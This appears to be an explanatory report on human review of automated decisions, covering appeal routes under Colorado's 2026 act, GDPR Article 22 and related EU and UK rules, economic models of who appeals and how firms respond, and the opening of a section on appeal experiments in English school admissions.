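# Who Triggers Human Review of Automated Decisions, and How Strategic Appeals Shape Outcomes

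## How an automated decision reaches a human reviewer

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or a case and that takes effect without a human judging the case first. Insurers, lenders, benefit agencies, tax assessors and online platforms all make them. For example, a Colorado insurer's software might check a householder's storm damage claim against her policy and refuse it without anyone at the company reading the claim. The refusal stands unless she asks for a person to review it. That depends on whether she knows that software made the decision, understands the grounds, thinks she could win and has the time.

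In human review, a person with the power to change an individual automated decision looks at it afresh. An appeal is a request for that review from someone with a stake in the decision. Much of the law on automated decisions relies on appeals to find mistakes, so which mistakes are found depends a good deal on who appeals.

### From refusal to remedy

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), due to take effect in January 2027, sets out how the householder can seek human review. The insurer must disclose its use of the software beforehand, though a prominent public notice or link is enough. Within thirty days of refusing her, it must send her a plain-language account of the decision and the software's part in it, along with an explanation of her rights. It must also give her a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal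 data used. She may then ask for instructions for correcting wrong data about her and an opportunity for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act sets no deadline for the review.

Cases drop out all along this route, some before the claimant has done anything. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) sets out a similar chain based on Australian administrative law, the rules under which people challenge government decisions. It begins with standing, which requires a person to show that the decision affects her. The main review tribunal can also act only where a statute gives it the power. Colorado's act likewise limits which decisions qualify. It covers decisions that deny, end or materially cut someone's access to services and opportunities such as insurance, credit, housing or work, or that offer her materially worse terms, and it exempts several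 fields, including fraud prevention. If a fraud-screening tool stopped the householder's claim, she may have no right under the act.

Next, the person affected has to receive notice of the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) summarises findings by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that some US states used algorithms without telling people of the decision, explaining it adequately or giving them enough information on how to appeal. Each of these failures gives a person grounds to sue, but cost, time and ignorance of their rights can keep people out of court. An easy appeal route is supposed to remove these same obstacles.

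A person can also receive notice of a decision but lack the information to challenge it. Houston's school district scored its teachers with a statistical system called EVAAS and ended some teachers' contracts based on the scores. The company behind the system treated its code and method as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union sued and, according to Lyons and colleagues, successfully argued that they could not meaningfully challenge a score without enough information about how it was calculated. Colorado's act leaves some of this problem in place, since an insurer may withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the claimant that it is withholding something.

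Then comes the request, where people who know about the decision and know that a route exists may still stay silent. The researcher Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 users of social media platforms about content moderation. Of these, 230 had appealed against a decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who held back did not know how to appeal, and others expected no reply. The people who did appeal often complained of missing instructions, of silence or of never reaching a human, so the pessimists had a point. (The near-even split describes people who answered a survey on moderation. It is no guide to how often users in general appeal.)

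A request that gets through may still not reach anyone who can help. Lyons and colleagues suggest that the organisation might run the appeal through an algorithm, which might return the same answer. A human reviewer can also repeat the system's answer. According to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, staff may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to contradict it. The briefing cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with an AI system's suggested classification. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists were making first readings, not reviewing appeals, but appeal reviewers will often see the software's answer too. Colorado's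 drafters seem to have had this problem in mind, as their act defines meaningful review as the work of a trained person who looks at the primary evidence, can approve, modify or override the decision, and does not default to the system's output.

The outcome for the claimant depends on the reviewer's powers and on the standard of review, which is the test the reviewer applies. In Australia, a merits reviewer considers whether the decision was the right one on the facts, law and policy, and can make a new decision. A court on judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful. If it was not, the court can send the case back to the original decision-maker, who may follow a proper procedure and refuse the claim again.

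An appeal also differs from what computer scientists call recourse, which Lyons and colleagues discuss. Recourse means telling a person what to change about herself to get a different answer next time, such as paying down a debt before applying for credit again. It assumes that the first answer was correct, so it does not help the householder if the software misread her policy.

The appeal rate is the share of appealable decisions that people appeal. The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes the decision. Organisations and journalists quote the overturn rate far more readily than they should, given what it measures, as a worked example below shows.

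### Three triggers and two kinds of error

Three types of event, called triggers, can send an automated decision to human review: a party asks for review, the system refers the case, or someone selects the case at random.

Letting a party request review can bring in relevant facts that the insurer's software lacks, such as the householder's knowledge that her roof was sound the week before the storm. But she has a reason to request it only when the decision went against her. An adverse error is a wrong decision against the party who holds the right to appeal, and a favourable error is a wrong decision in that party's favour. If the software pays her neighbour for damage that his policy excludes, he has no reason to ask for a human to check. A right of appeal that only claimants hold can therefore correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful payments, however good the reviewers are.

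In ordinary litigation, either side can usually appeal if it loses, so someone has a reason to look for errors in both directions. With automated decisions, the right to appeal normally belongs only to the person the decision is about, so errors in that person's favour usually go unappealed. This is reasonable in part because the organisation controls the software and can change its thresholds or recheck payments without permission. Some may also favour the imbalance because they think wrongly refusing benefits does more harm than wrongly awarding them. But errors in a person's favour can still harm others. When an insurer wrongly pays for a new roof, for example, other policyholders bear the cost and are not told about it.

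The system can also refer cases to a human reviewer itself. The software assigns each case a confidence score, or checks it against a list of warning signs, and passes the doubtful ones to a person before or instead of deciding. This can catch errors that favor or harm the claimant, who doesn't have to do anything. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare eligibility system that ought to hand over a file when income records conflict with declared income, or when an applicant reports hardship that no document shows. It also warns against assuming that such handovers will happen. A system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody built a mechanism for deferring to a human. A harder problem is that a referral rule based on the system's estimate of its own uncertainty will miss cases where the software is wrong but registers no doubt. The briefing describes Babylon Health's symptom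 checker, which British patients used through a National Health Service scheme and which, according to the health regulator in 2018, missed serious conditions such as heart attacks.

Random selection sends decisions to a reviewer regardless of the claimant's motives or the software's confidence. Every decision has a known chance of selection, so the reviewer sees errors against and in favour of claimants in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and can estimate how often the system is wrong. However, most of the reviewer's effort goes to correct decisions, and most people who received wrong decisions are never selected.

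A hypothetical example shows how the appeal rate, the overturn rate and the error rate can differ. Suppose the insurer's software handles 10,000 claims, pays 8,000 and refuses 2,000. It wrongly refuses 200 claims and wrongly pays 400, which makes 600 errors, or an error rate of 6%. One hundred refused claimants appeal, so the appeal rate is 5%. Sixty of them were wrongly refused, and reviewers reverse 50 of those refusals and no correct ones, so the overturn rate is 50%. Only 10% of all refusals were wrong, so treating the overturn rate as the share of wrong refusals would overstate it fivefold. The 95% of refused claimants who did not appeal include 140 who had a good case, so the lack of an appeal does not mean a refusal was correct. After the appeals, 150 wrongful refusals and all 400 wrongful payments still stand.

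The overturn rate was 50% only because people with good cases were much more likely to appeal (60 out of 200) than people with bad ones (40 out of 1,800). If both groups had appealed at the same rate of 5%, the hundred appeals would have contained about ten wrongful refusals, and the overturn rate could not have passed 10%, even though the software was the same. This effect is called selection, meaning that the decisions people appeal differ systematically from the ones they leave alone. An overturn rate reflects that difference as well as the quality of the system and how strict the reviewers are.

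If the insurer checked a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 decisions without error, it should expect to find about four wrongful refusals and eight wrongful payments. This would put few things right for customers, but it would measure the overall error rate fairly well, at near 6%, give or take about three percentage points. It would also show that wrongful payments outnumber wrongful refusals, which no number of appeals could reveal. We can't tell how well the referral rule would work on these claims without knowing whether the errors cluster where the software is unsure. The insurer can find that out only by checking a random sample of the cases that were not referred.

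Audits can also examine a whole system without reopening individual cases. Lyons and colleagues observe that individual appeals may never expose a bias built into an algorithm, because each reviewer sees only one file, and that an audit of the whole system is better suited to finding it. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, points out that current laws require audits on a fixed schedule or after a change to the software. New York City requires a bias audit of hiring tools every year, and the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a system. Liu's data on property tax valuations around Chicago show that unfairness can change between required audits. In the southern suburbs, the degree to which officials over-assessed cheaper homes changed by nearly a fifth while every assessed value stayed frozen, because market prices had shifted.

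### Who may demand a human by law

The best-known right is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22(1) gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises them. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. The article does not specify the reviewer's powers. Lyons and colleagues report that official guidance suggests an internal review by the organisation that made the decision, but does not specify how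 to conduct it. However, the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines call for a reviewer with the authority and capability to change the decision.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk at the insurer glances at each refusal and clicks to confirm it, the company can argue that a human made the decision and that the article does not apply. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement in Durham, England, where police used a tool called HART to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score. The EDPS considers a decision still automated in effect when a human accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, though it presents this as an observation about oversight, not a legal interpretation.

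The Court of Justice of the EU addressed part of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving the agency's score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the applicant would be left unprotected, because the agency would not count as having made a decision and the bank could not explain the score. The ruling makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by having a bank employee nominally approve the decision. National courts must still work out, case by case, what counts as drawing strongly on a score, and the ruling's reach is less certain where one organisation both produces the recommendation and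 acts on it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, reads the new text as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states have resisted the change. An April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions but loosens one of them by letting a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the same decision. This concession is significant because a human could make nearly any decision about a contract, given enough time. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the wording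 on Article 22 may have changed between April and then. Talks with the European Parliament begin once its members have agreed a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 remains the law until the two sides agree on a text.

People who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers, will have a stronger right to review in the EU. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers decisions that an automated system makes or supports, so it doesn't matter whether a decision was "solely" automated. A worker may ask the platform to review a decision and must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. The people who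 oversee the system must have authority to override it. Workers don't have to request human involvement in the most serious decisions, because a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that permit most solely automated decisions, keeping tight restrictions mainly for those that use sensitive data such as health records. But anyone subject to a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement must be able to learn of it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act does not explicitly require that the person who intervenes be able to reverse the outcome, though the right to contest it would be worth little otherwise. Many more decisions may now be made without a human, and the people affected have to ask for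 one to be involved.

Colorado's new act has a similar history. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026 to replace a broader 2024 law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The 2024 law would have made companies assess the impact of their systems at deployment, every year afterwards and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Liu notes that the replacement drops these assessments and centres on notice, explanation and human review. The state has therefore given up scheduled checks and kept human review, which depends on people complaining.

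The remaining right is broad on paper. It belongs to consumers, including employees and job applicants, and covers any adverse decision on which the software had a real influence, even if a human approved it. The Colorado General Assembly is also more explicit than EU or British legislators about the reviewer's power to override. But the term "commercially reasonable" is vague, and a company that issues thousands of refusals a week will be tempted to interpret it in its own favor. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review right by the start date. He alone enforces the act, under the state's consumer protection law. Individuals have no right to sue under the act, so a householder whose insurer ignores her request can complain to his office, with no guarantee that it will act.

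There are also narrower regimes, such as the complaint routes for platform users under the EU's Digital Services Act and the US rules on appeals against health insurance denials. Scholars disagree about whether a right to human review is a wise safeguard.

### What kinds of evidence there are

None of these laws determines how many people will use the right, whether those with good cases will be the ones who do, or how an insurer will behave once it has learned who complains. Economists can use theory to work out who should appeal, given the burden of appealing, the size of the stake and the chance of winning, and how the organisation should respond. Their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions about what people know. Researchers can test some of those assumptions in laboratory experiments, where they know the correct decision in every case and can randomly assign the right to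 appeal. However, the stakes are small, and participants have usually first encountered the system only an hour earlier.

In professional tennis and baseball, researchers can use cameras to check calls that nobody challenged and count the errors that players let pass, which is very hard to do elsewhere. Human officials usually make the calls and machines review them, the reverse of the householder's situation, but the choice of when to use one of a limited number of challenges is much the same.

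Records from health insurers, online platforms and property tax offices cover very large numbers of cases with real stakes. But as in the worked example, usually only the appealed cases get a second decision, so the correct answer for the rest stays unknown. Case reports from benefit systems can trace how a faulty rule kept producing wrong decisions for years even though people could appeal, but they do not establish how common such failures are. Comparisons of different reviewers on similar cases can help show whether it matters who employs the reviewer, provided that the cases really are similar.

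## What economic theory predicts about who appeals

In the hypothetical example of the Colorado insurer, 30% of the wrongly refused claimants appealed and only about 2% of the rightly refused ones did. Economists have tried to work out why a gap like that should open up, starting from what an appeal costs and what it might bring. In the simplest version, a refused claimant appeals when

*p* × *G* > *c*

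Here *p* is the householder's estimate of the chance of a reversal, *G* is what a reversal is worth to her, and *c* is her cost of appealing, including her time and worry. If a reversal is worth $8,000 to her and she puts her chances at 30%, she should be willing to spend up to $2,400 on the appeal. Where a rule caps unsuccessful challenges, losing one also uses up a challenge she could have saved for a worse decision later.

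Small errors therefore tend to go uncorrected. A wrongful refusal of a $50 claim will usually stand if the appeal takes an afternoon, even if the mistake is obvious. And because *p* is a belief, a claimant with an excellent case won't appeal if she thinks nobody reads appeals.

An appeal can be worthwhile for the claimant even when its total cost to everyone exceeds its benefit. The legal economist Steven Shavell (2010) gives an example in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* in which a reversal is worth $250,000 and an appeal costs the appellant $40,000, her opponent $30,000 and the court $30,000. She will appeal whenever her chance of winning exceeds 16%, but the appeal repays its full cost only above 40%. An appeal can also be worth more to society than to the appellant, since a reversal that clarifies a rule may help many people who contributed nothing to the appeal. About three-quarters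 of appeals in US courts fail, according to Shavell, but this need not mean that appellants misjudge their chances, because a one-in-four chance of winning easily justifies the appellant's own costs in his example.

Shavell proposes letting appellants ask for a cheap preliminary look. Suppose it costs $20,000 in all and lets the court learn whether the real chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. For a case that starts at 50%, going straight to a full appeal yields an average net gain of $25,000. Taking the preliminary look, and continuing only if the chance is 90%, yields $42,500, because half of these cases stop before the $100,000 expense of a full appeal. In this example the look is worth its cost when the initial chance lies between 23% and 69%. Below that range too few cases would get through it, and above it most would go on to a full appeal anyway. Shavell would let appellants decide whether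 to request the look because they know most about their own chances at the outset. An insurer that puts every appeal through a quick triage also uses a preliminary look, but doesn't give appellants that choice.

### How people with good cases select themselves

An older paper by Shavell (1995), *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, used the same logic to explain why legal systems let losing parties start appeals, when higher courts could pick cases to recheck themselves. Losing parties often know whether the decision was wrong. If those who know they were wronged are the ones who appeal, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing only a fraction of the cases. Shavell argued that this may be cheaper than making every trial more accurate. (That comparison is less favourable to appeals when software makes the first decision. A better trial costs more every time, whereas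 an insurer can pay once for a better model and use it on every claim.)

*Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) points out that the argument requires people to recognise errors and reviewers to be more accurate than the first decider. The argument also works best if everyone faces roughly the same cost of appealing. A new example shows how much each condition matters.

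Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and a reversal is worth 100 to any claimant. Reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong refusals they see and 10% of the correct ones. An appeal is then worth 90 on average to a claimant who was wrongly refused and 10 to one who was correctly refused. If an appeal costs between 10 and 90, only the wrongly refused claimants will appeal.

| Cost of appealing | Who appeals | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Errors left |
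|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for everyone | All the wronged | 200 | 180 | 90% | 20 |
| 5 for everyone | Everyone refused | 1,000 | 260 | 26% | 100 |
| Above 90 for half the wronged, 20 for everyone else | Half the wronged | 100 | 90 | 90% | 110 |

At a cost of 20, only wrongly refused claimants appeal, and reviewers correct 180 of the 200 errors. At a cost of 5, the 800 rightly refused claimants appeal too. Reviewers still correct 180 wrongful refusals, but they also grant 80 claims that they should refuse, which leaves 20 wrongful refusals and 80 wrongful grants. In the last row, appealing costs half of the wrongly refused claimants more than 90, perhaps because they don't read English well or can't take a day off work. These 100 claimants don't appeal, and reviewers fail to correct 10 of the other 100 wrongful refusals, so 110 remain.

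The sorting disappears if claimants can't tell whether the software wronged them. Each then faces the same average chance of reversal, 26%, so all 1,000 appeal if appealing costs 20 and none do if it costs 30. This may well be the usual position of people turned down by a proprietary score, like the Houston teachers before they sued.

Poor reviewers do even more damage. Suppose they reverse 60% of wrong refusals and 40% of right ones. An appeal is now worth 40 even to people with bad cases and costs only 20, so everyone appeals. The reviewers correct 120 errors but create 320 new ones, which leaves the insurer with 400 errors in total, twice as many as it would have made with no appeals.

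Another objection, made by Schwartz (1995) in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, was that even a good reviewer would undo the sorting if she were rational. If only wronged claimants appeal, a reviewer who knows this can reverse every refusal without reading the file. But then rightly refused claimants could spend 20 and be sure of gaining 100, so all 800 would appeal. Shavell had foreseen this problem and proposed procedural rules to stop reviewers from treating the appeal itself as evidence. Schwartz answered that a reviewer has no reason to follow such a rule once she has the case. He also doubted that bad appeals cost much more to bring than good ones, so he saw no other way to deter the bad ones. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, stood by the assumption that reviewers consider only what happened in the first decision.

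Chopard and colleagues side with Shavell, arguing that appeals courts in practice reconsider cases in full. That seems right for judges, but a claims reviewer with a daily quota may be more tempted to take shortcuts. If most of the appeals she sees are weak, the shortcut will be to reject them.

### What the overturn rate leaves out

The table again shows that the overturn rate does not measure accuracy. The first and last rows have the same overturn rate, but more than five times as many errors survive in the last. The middle row has by far the lowest overturn rate, but only slightly fewer errors than the last.

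The reversal rate can also stay the same when the software's accuracy changes. When appealing costs 20, only people who were wrongly refused appeal, so reviewers would reverse 90% of appeals whether the software got 50 refusals wrong or 500. With 500 errors there would be ten times as many appeals, but a rise in appeals is a useful sign of more errors only if the cost of appealing has not changed. The number of successful appeals is a lower bound on the number of errors only if reviewers rarely reverse correct decisions. When appealing costs 5, they reverse 260 refusals, though only 200 were wrong.

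Lawyers have known a version of this problem since Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Their model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Both sides know the standard, but each misjudges somewhat where the case lies. They go to trial when

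*P*ₚ − *P*𝒹 > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *P*ₚ and *P*𝒹 are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *C* is the total cost of a trial, *S* the total cost of settling and *J* the sum at stake. In other words, they fight when they disagree by enough to outweigh what a settlement would save.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains why the cases that go to trial are mostly close ones. If a plaintiff thinks her case lies exactly on the legal standard, she puts her chance of winning at 50%. A defendant who places the case one standard deviation lower puts it at 16%, and with estimates 34 percentage points apart, they are likely to go to trial. If she thinks her case lies two standard deviations below the standard, the same difference of opinion produces estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, and they will almost certainly settle. If both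 sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches 50% as both get better at judging cases, regardless of how many plaintiffs were in the right to begin with.

The 50% prediction became famous, but it has only modest support in the data, and most other models of litigation do not produce it. Klerman and Lee think Priest and Klein's lasting contribution is the point about selection, which holds under nearly all the models and has extensive evidence behind it. They also reject Priest and Klein's claim that analysts can infer nothing about the law or the quality of cases from win rates. Analysts can draw such inferences, but only with a model of which cases reach court.

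There is even less reason to expect the 50% figure to hold for automated decisions. A refused claimant and an insurer do not usually bargain before she files an internal appeal, and she may not know enough to form a sensible estimate of her chances. The point about selection still applies, and a less famous prediction, which has partial support, may also apply. If the defendant has more to lose from an adverse judgment than the plaintiff has to gain, plaintiffs should win fewer than half of the cases that reach trial. Insurers are often in that position, since one ruling can affect thousands of similar claims.

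### What the first decider does about the threat

The analysis so far has assumed that the software refuses the same claims whatever happens on appeal. In practice, whoever sets it up can anticipate appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a decider who would like to depart from the correct decision and a reviewer who, as everyone knows, would always restore it. If the correct decision is *d* and an appeal costs each side *c*, nobody will appeal a decision between *d* − *c* and *d* + *c*. The decider therefore picks the decision it likes best in that range.

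Suppose the insurer owes the householder $10,000, would rather pay $7,000, and knows that an appeal would cost her $600. It pays her $9,400. She doesn't appeal, because recovering the missing $600 would cost her just as much. The threat of an appeal has reduced the underpayment from $3,000 to $600, but it can't reduce it below the cost of appealing. If the insurer had wanted to pay $9,700, it would have done so, and the right of appeal would have made no difference.

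This threat costs nothing to maintain in the model, because nobody ever has to appeal. A low appeal rate could therefore mean that the threat is working very well, or that appealing is too expensive for the threat to work at all, and the appeal rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

The range widens if there are several stages of appeal. If the householder must spend $600 on an internal appeal and another $1,500 on an outside one, and the internal reviewers also prefer low payments, the first decision can fall short by as much as $2,100. In Shavell's basic model, the decider knows what an appeal would cost. If that cost differs between people and the insurer can predict it, for example with software that estimates how likely a person is to appeal, each person can expect to be underpaid by up to her own cost of appealing. Those who find it hardest to complain do worst.

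When the decider knows how the cost of appealing varies across people but not what it is for each person, it will sometimes misjudge someone and face an appeal. In that case, it chooses a decision between the one it prefers and the correct one, and a larger penalty for being reversed moves its choice closer to the correct one. If reversal only means paying what it already owed, the decider faces little penalty.

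When only one party can appeal, as with people who apply to the US Social Security Administration for benefits, Shavell notes that the threat of appeal does not deter wrong decisions in that party's favour. Random checks can deter errors in either direction, but only if the penalty is large enough. If the decider gains 100 from a wrong decision and inspectors check 2% of decisions, the penalty has to exceed 4,900. Unlike inspectors, people who appeal know which decisions are likely to be wrong, so Shavell calls appeals "monitoring from below by an informed party". Either method can be better, depending on the costs.

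The effect of cheaper appeals depends on whether reviewers make mistakes. In Shavell's basic model they never do, so nobody has a reason to bring a bad appeal, and a full subsidy brings decisions all the way to the correct point. When reviewers are fallible, free appeals attract people who hope to benefit from an error. In the worked example, where reviewers can err, cutting the cost of an appeal from 20 to 5 raised the number of errors from 20 to 100.

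### Why a firm may live with wrongful refusals

The firm's incentives are easier to see when it refuses a claim in full. Suppose each wrongful refusal saves an insurer 100 and each appeal costs it 20 to handle. As before, reviewers reverse 90% of the wrongful refusals that reach them. If every wronged claimant appeals, the insurer spends an average of 110 per wrongful refusal on handling and repayment, so it loses 10 by refusing. If only 5% appeal, the average cost falls to 5.50 and the insurer gains 94.50. To cancel that gain, regulators would have to fine it 2,100 for each reversal, or 21 times the value of the claim.

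This can happen without anyone at the insurer intending it. A manager who tunes the software by looking at losses and complaints will see wrongful payments as losses and most wrongful refusals as savings, so she has good reason to correct the wrongful payments but little reason to look for wrongful refusals. The calculation leaves out lost customers, bad publicity and regulatory investigations, any of which might reverse the result. It also assumes that the firm does not care whether it pays what it owes, though many firms do.

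Yet a decision-maker who cares about the final outcome may still be careless with the first decision. Chopard and colleagues model a trial judge who dislikes errors and also dislikes being reversed. Without appeals, the judge's loss from each error is *αh*, where *h* is the harm to society and *α* is how much the judge minds it. With appeals that correct a share *q* of errors, the loss is (1 − *q*)*αh* + *qz*, where *z* is the embarrassment of a reversal. If the judge minds the harm more than the embarrassment, appeals reduce this loss and give the judge less reason to be careful. With *αh* at 100, *z* at 20 and *q* at 0.9, the loss falls from 100 to 28. The full model is about criminal trials and includes effects on crime, which make the overall result ambiguous. Well-meaning engineers could similarly release a system early because they expect appeals to catch the worst mistakes, but if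 only 5% of people appeal, most of those mistakes will stand.

Firms can also choose which appeals to fight. In *Why the Haves Come Out Ahead*, Galanter (1974) notes that one case can affect a whole class of later ones, and that courts encourage parties to settle because they can't hear everything in full. This favours what he called repeat players, such as insurers and agencies that repeatedly face the same kind of dispute. As *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead* (1999) summarises his argument, a repeat player can accept losing any single case, so it can "play for rules", settling quietly where it expects a bad ruling and fighting where it expects a good one. A person with a single case mostly cares about winning it.

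Suppose the householder's appeal would reveal that the software misreads a common clause about roofs. If she has a 60% chance of a ruling that would oblige the insurer to reopen 500 similar refusals worth 100 each, fighting her would cost the insurer 30,000 on average. Paying her costs only 100, but the software then goes on misreading the clause. An insurer may also fight a claim that would be cheaper to pay if it fears that paying will encourage others to appeal.

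Concessions also distort the overturn rate. In the case where everyone appeals at a cost of 5, suppose the insurer concedes 150 of the 200 good appeals before review. Reviewers then see 850 appeals and reverse 125, so the overturn rate falls from 26% to about 15%. The number of errors also falls, from 100 to 85. An outsider who saw only the overturn rate could not tell how many appeals the insurer had conceded.

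How much of this happens is disputed. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary on Galanter's article and the research that followed it, argues that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that the better-off party usually wins. The mechanism also depends on decisions that bind later cases. If internal reviewers' decisions set no precedent, an insurer has less reason to settle a strong appeal, but a successful appeal also doesn't help later claimants.

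### When someone else controls the route to review

A company that supplies decision software may influence which cases get human attention even if no claimant asks for it. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a supplier that sees an accurate score for each case and sends advice to a human decision-maker, who has the final say and can pay to open a review. If the decision is wrong, the two share the loss.

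Because a review takes effort, the human decision-maker starts one only when the advice leaves her unsure enough. The supplier therefore designs its advice around the points at which she would start or stop reviewing, and drops finer distinctions. For instance, it might mark both a claim with a 45% chance of being valid and one with a 60% chance as "unclear", even though she would have refused the first and paid the second if she had seen the scores. Yang finds that this can send the wrong cases to review. The human and the software together can then do worse than the better of the two alone, even though the model assumes she is neither careless nor too trusting of machines. Making her bear more of the loss reduces the problem. The claimant would see none of this, which is an argument for keeping a right of appeal alongside referral by the system.

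A decider can also choose who gets recourse. Olckers and Walsh (2026), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, study when a lender gains by offering it, as Apple does when it invites some rejected credit card applicants to qualify by paying down their debts. In their main case, the lender accepts applicants with high scores, offers recourse to those in the middle, and rejects those with low scores outright, including anyone whose score is falsely low. Some applicants in the middle are better off because they would otherwise have been refused, but others would have been accepted and now have to spend months meeting the lender's conditions.

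### When software drafts the appeal

Almost everything above depends on the cost of appealing, and for many people that cost is mostly the work of writing. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model what happens when consumer AI does part of it. A person with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, represent herself or drop the matter. A lawyer costs more but wins more often. If a successful outcome is worth *v*, she represents herself when

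(1 − *a*)*d* / *π*ₛ ≤ *v* ≤ (*p* − (1 − *a*)*d*) / (*π*ₗ − *π*ₛ)

where *d* is the cost of drafting, *a* is the share of it that AI removes, *p* is now the lawyer's fee, and *π*ₛ and *π*ₗ are the chances of winning alone and with a lawyer.

Suppose a lawyer charges $3,000 and wins 80% of the time, while a person acting alone spends $500 worth of effort on drafting and wins 50% of the time. Without AI, people handle matters worth between $1,000 and about $8,300 themselves. If AI removes 80% of the drafting cost, that range widens to between $200 and about $9,700. People then pursue small claims they used to abandon, and some who used to hire a lawyer for larger claims now act alone, saving most of the fee but winning less often.

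Zhang and colleagues also find that more people are going to US federal courts without a lawyer. In civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They estimate that the share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend. The rise was particularly large in several kinds of case that need a lot of drafting, which fits their explanation, though the data do not show who used AI. All three researchers work for micro1, which produces legal-AI benchmarks, but the court figures do not depend on those benchmarks. Filing a federal lawsuit is also a much bigger undertaking than appealing against an insurer's refusal, and researchers have some direct evidence on AI-drafted insurance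 appeals.

The model holds the chances of winning fixed, so it can't show whether the extra claims have merit. The worked example suggests that this depends on how far costs fall. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, the hard-pressed half of the people wrongly refused face a cost of 100 and everyone else faces 20. If AI cuts every cost by 40%, to 60 and 12, everyone wrongly refused appeals and those rightly refused still don't. Errors drop from 110 to 20. If AI cuts costs by 80%, to 20 and 4, everyone appeals. Reviewers then have ten times as many files as at the start, and 100 errors remain. Reviewers would probably also become less accurate under that load, which the example ignores.

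Whether the deeper cut is still worthwhile depends partly on how much worse it is to refuse a valid claim than to pay an invalid one. If the two are equally bad, reducing errors from 110 to 100 is hardly worth the trouble. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the total harm falls from 550 to 180. How to weigh the two errors is a moral judgement that neither economists nor more data will settle.

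Data could answer many of the remaining questions. To tell which row of the table a real system resembles, researchers need to know how often people appeal when they were wrongly refused and when they were rightly refused, and how often reviewers reverse the decision in each group. This requires working out the correct decision even in cases that nobody appealed. Researchers would also have to track what the firm does after it loses. The theory predicts that an insurer will fix its software after a run of reversals, but that with a lower appeal rate or a smaller penalty, it will pay the people who complained and leave the software as it is.

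## Experiments on how people use a right to appeal

In theory, a right of appeal corrects many errors at low cost if people can tell good cases from bad ones and appeal only the good ones. Experimenters know which cases are good, so they can check whether people do this. *School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026) tests this in a simplified version of school admissions in England, where an algorithm assigns places, parents can appeal, and an independent panel decides the appeals.

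### School places in England

Parents in England rank the schools they would like for their child. An algorithm then assigns places using these rankings and each school's priorities, such as distance from home. Parents can appeal against a refusal for free, but they must file a separate appeal for each school.

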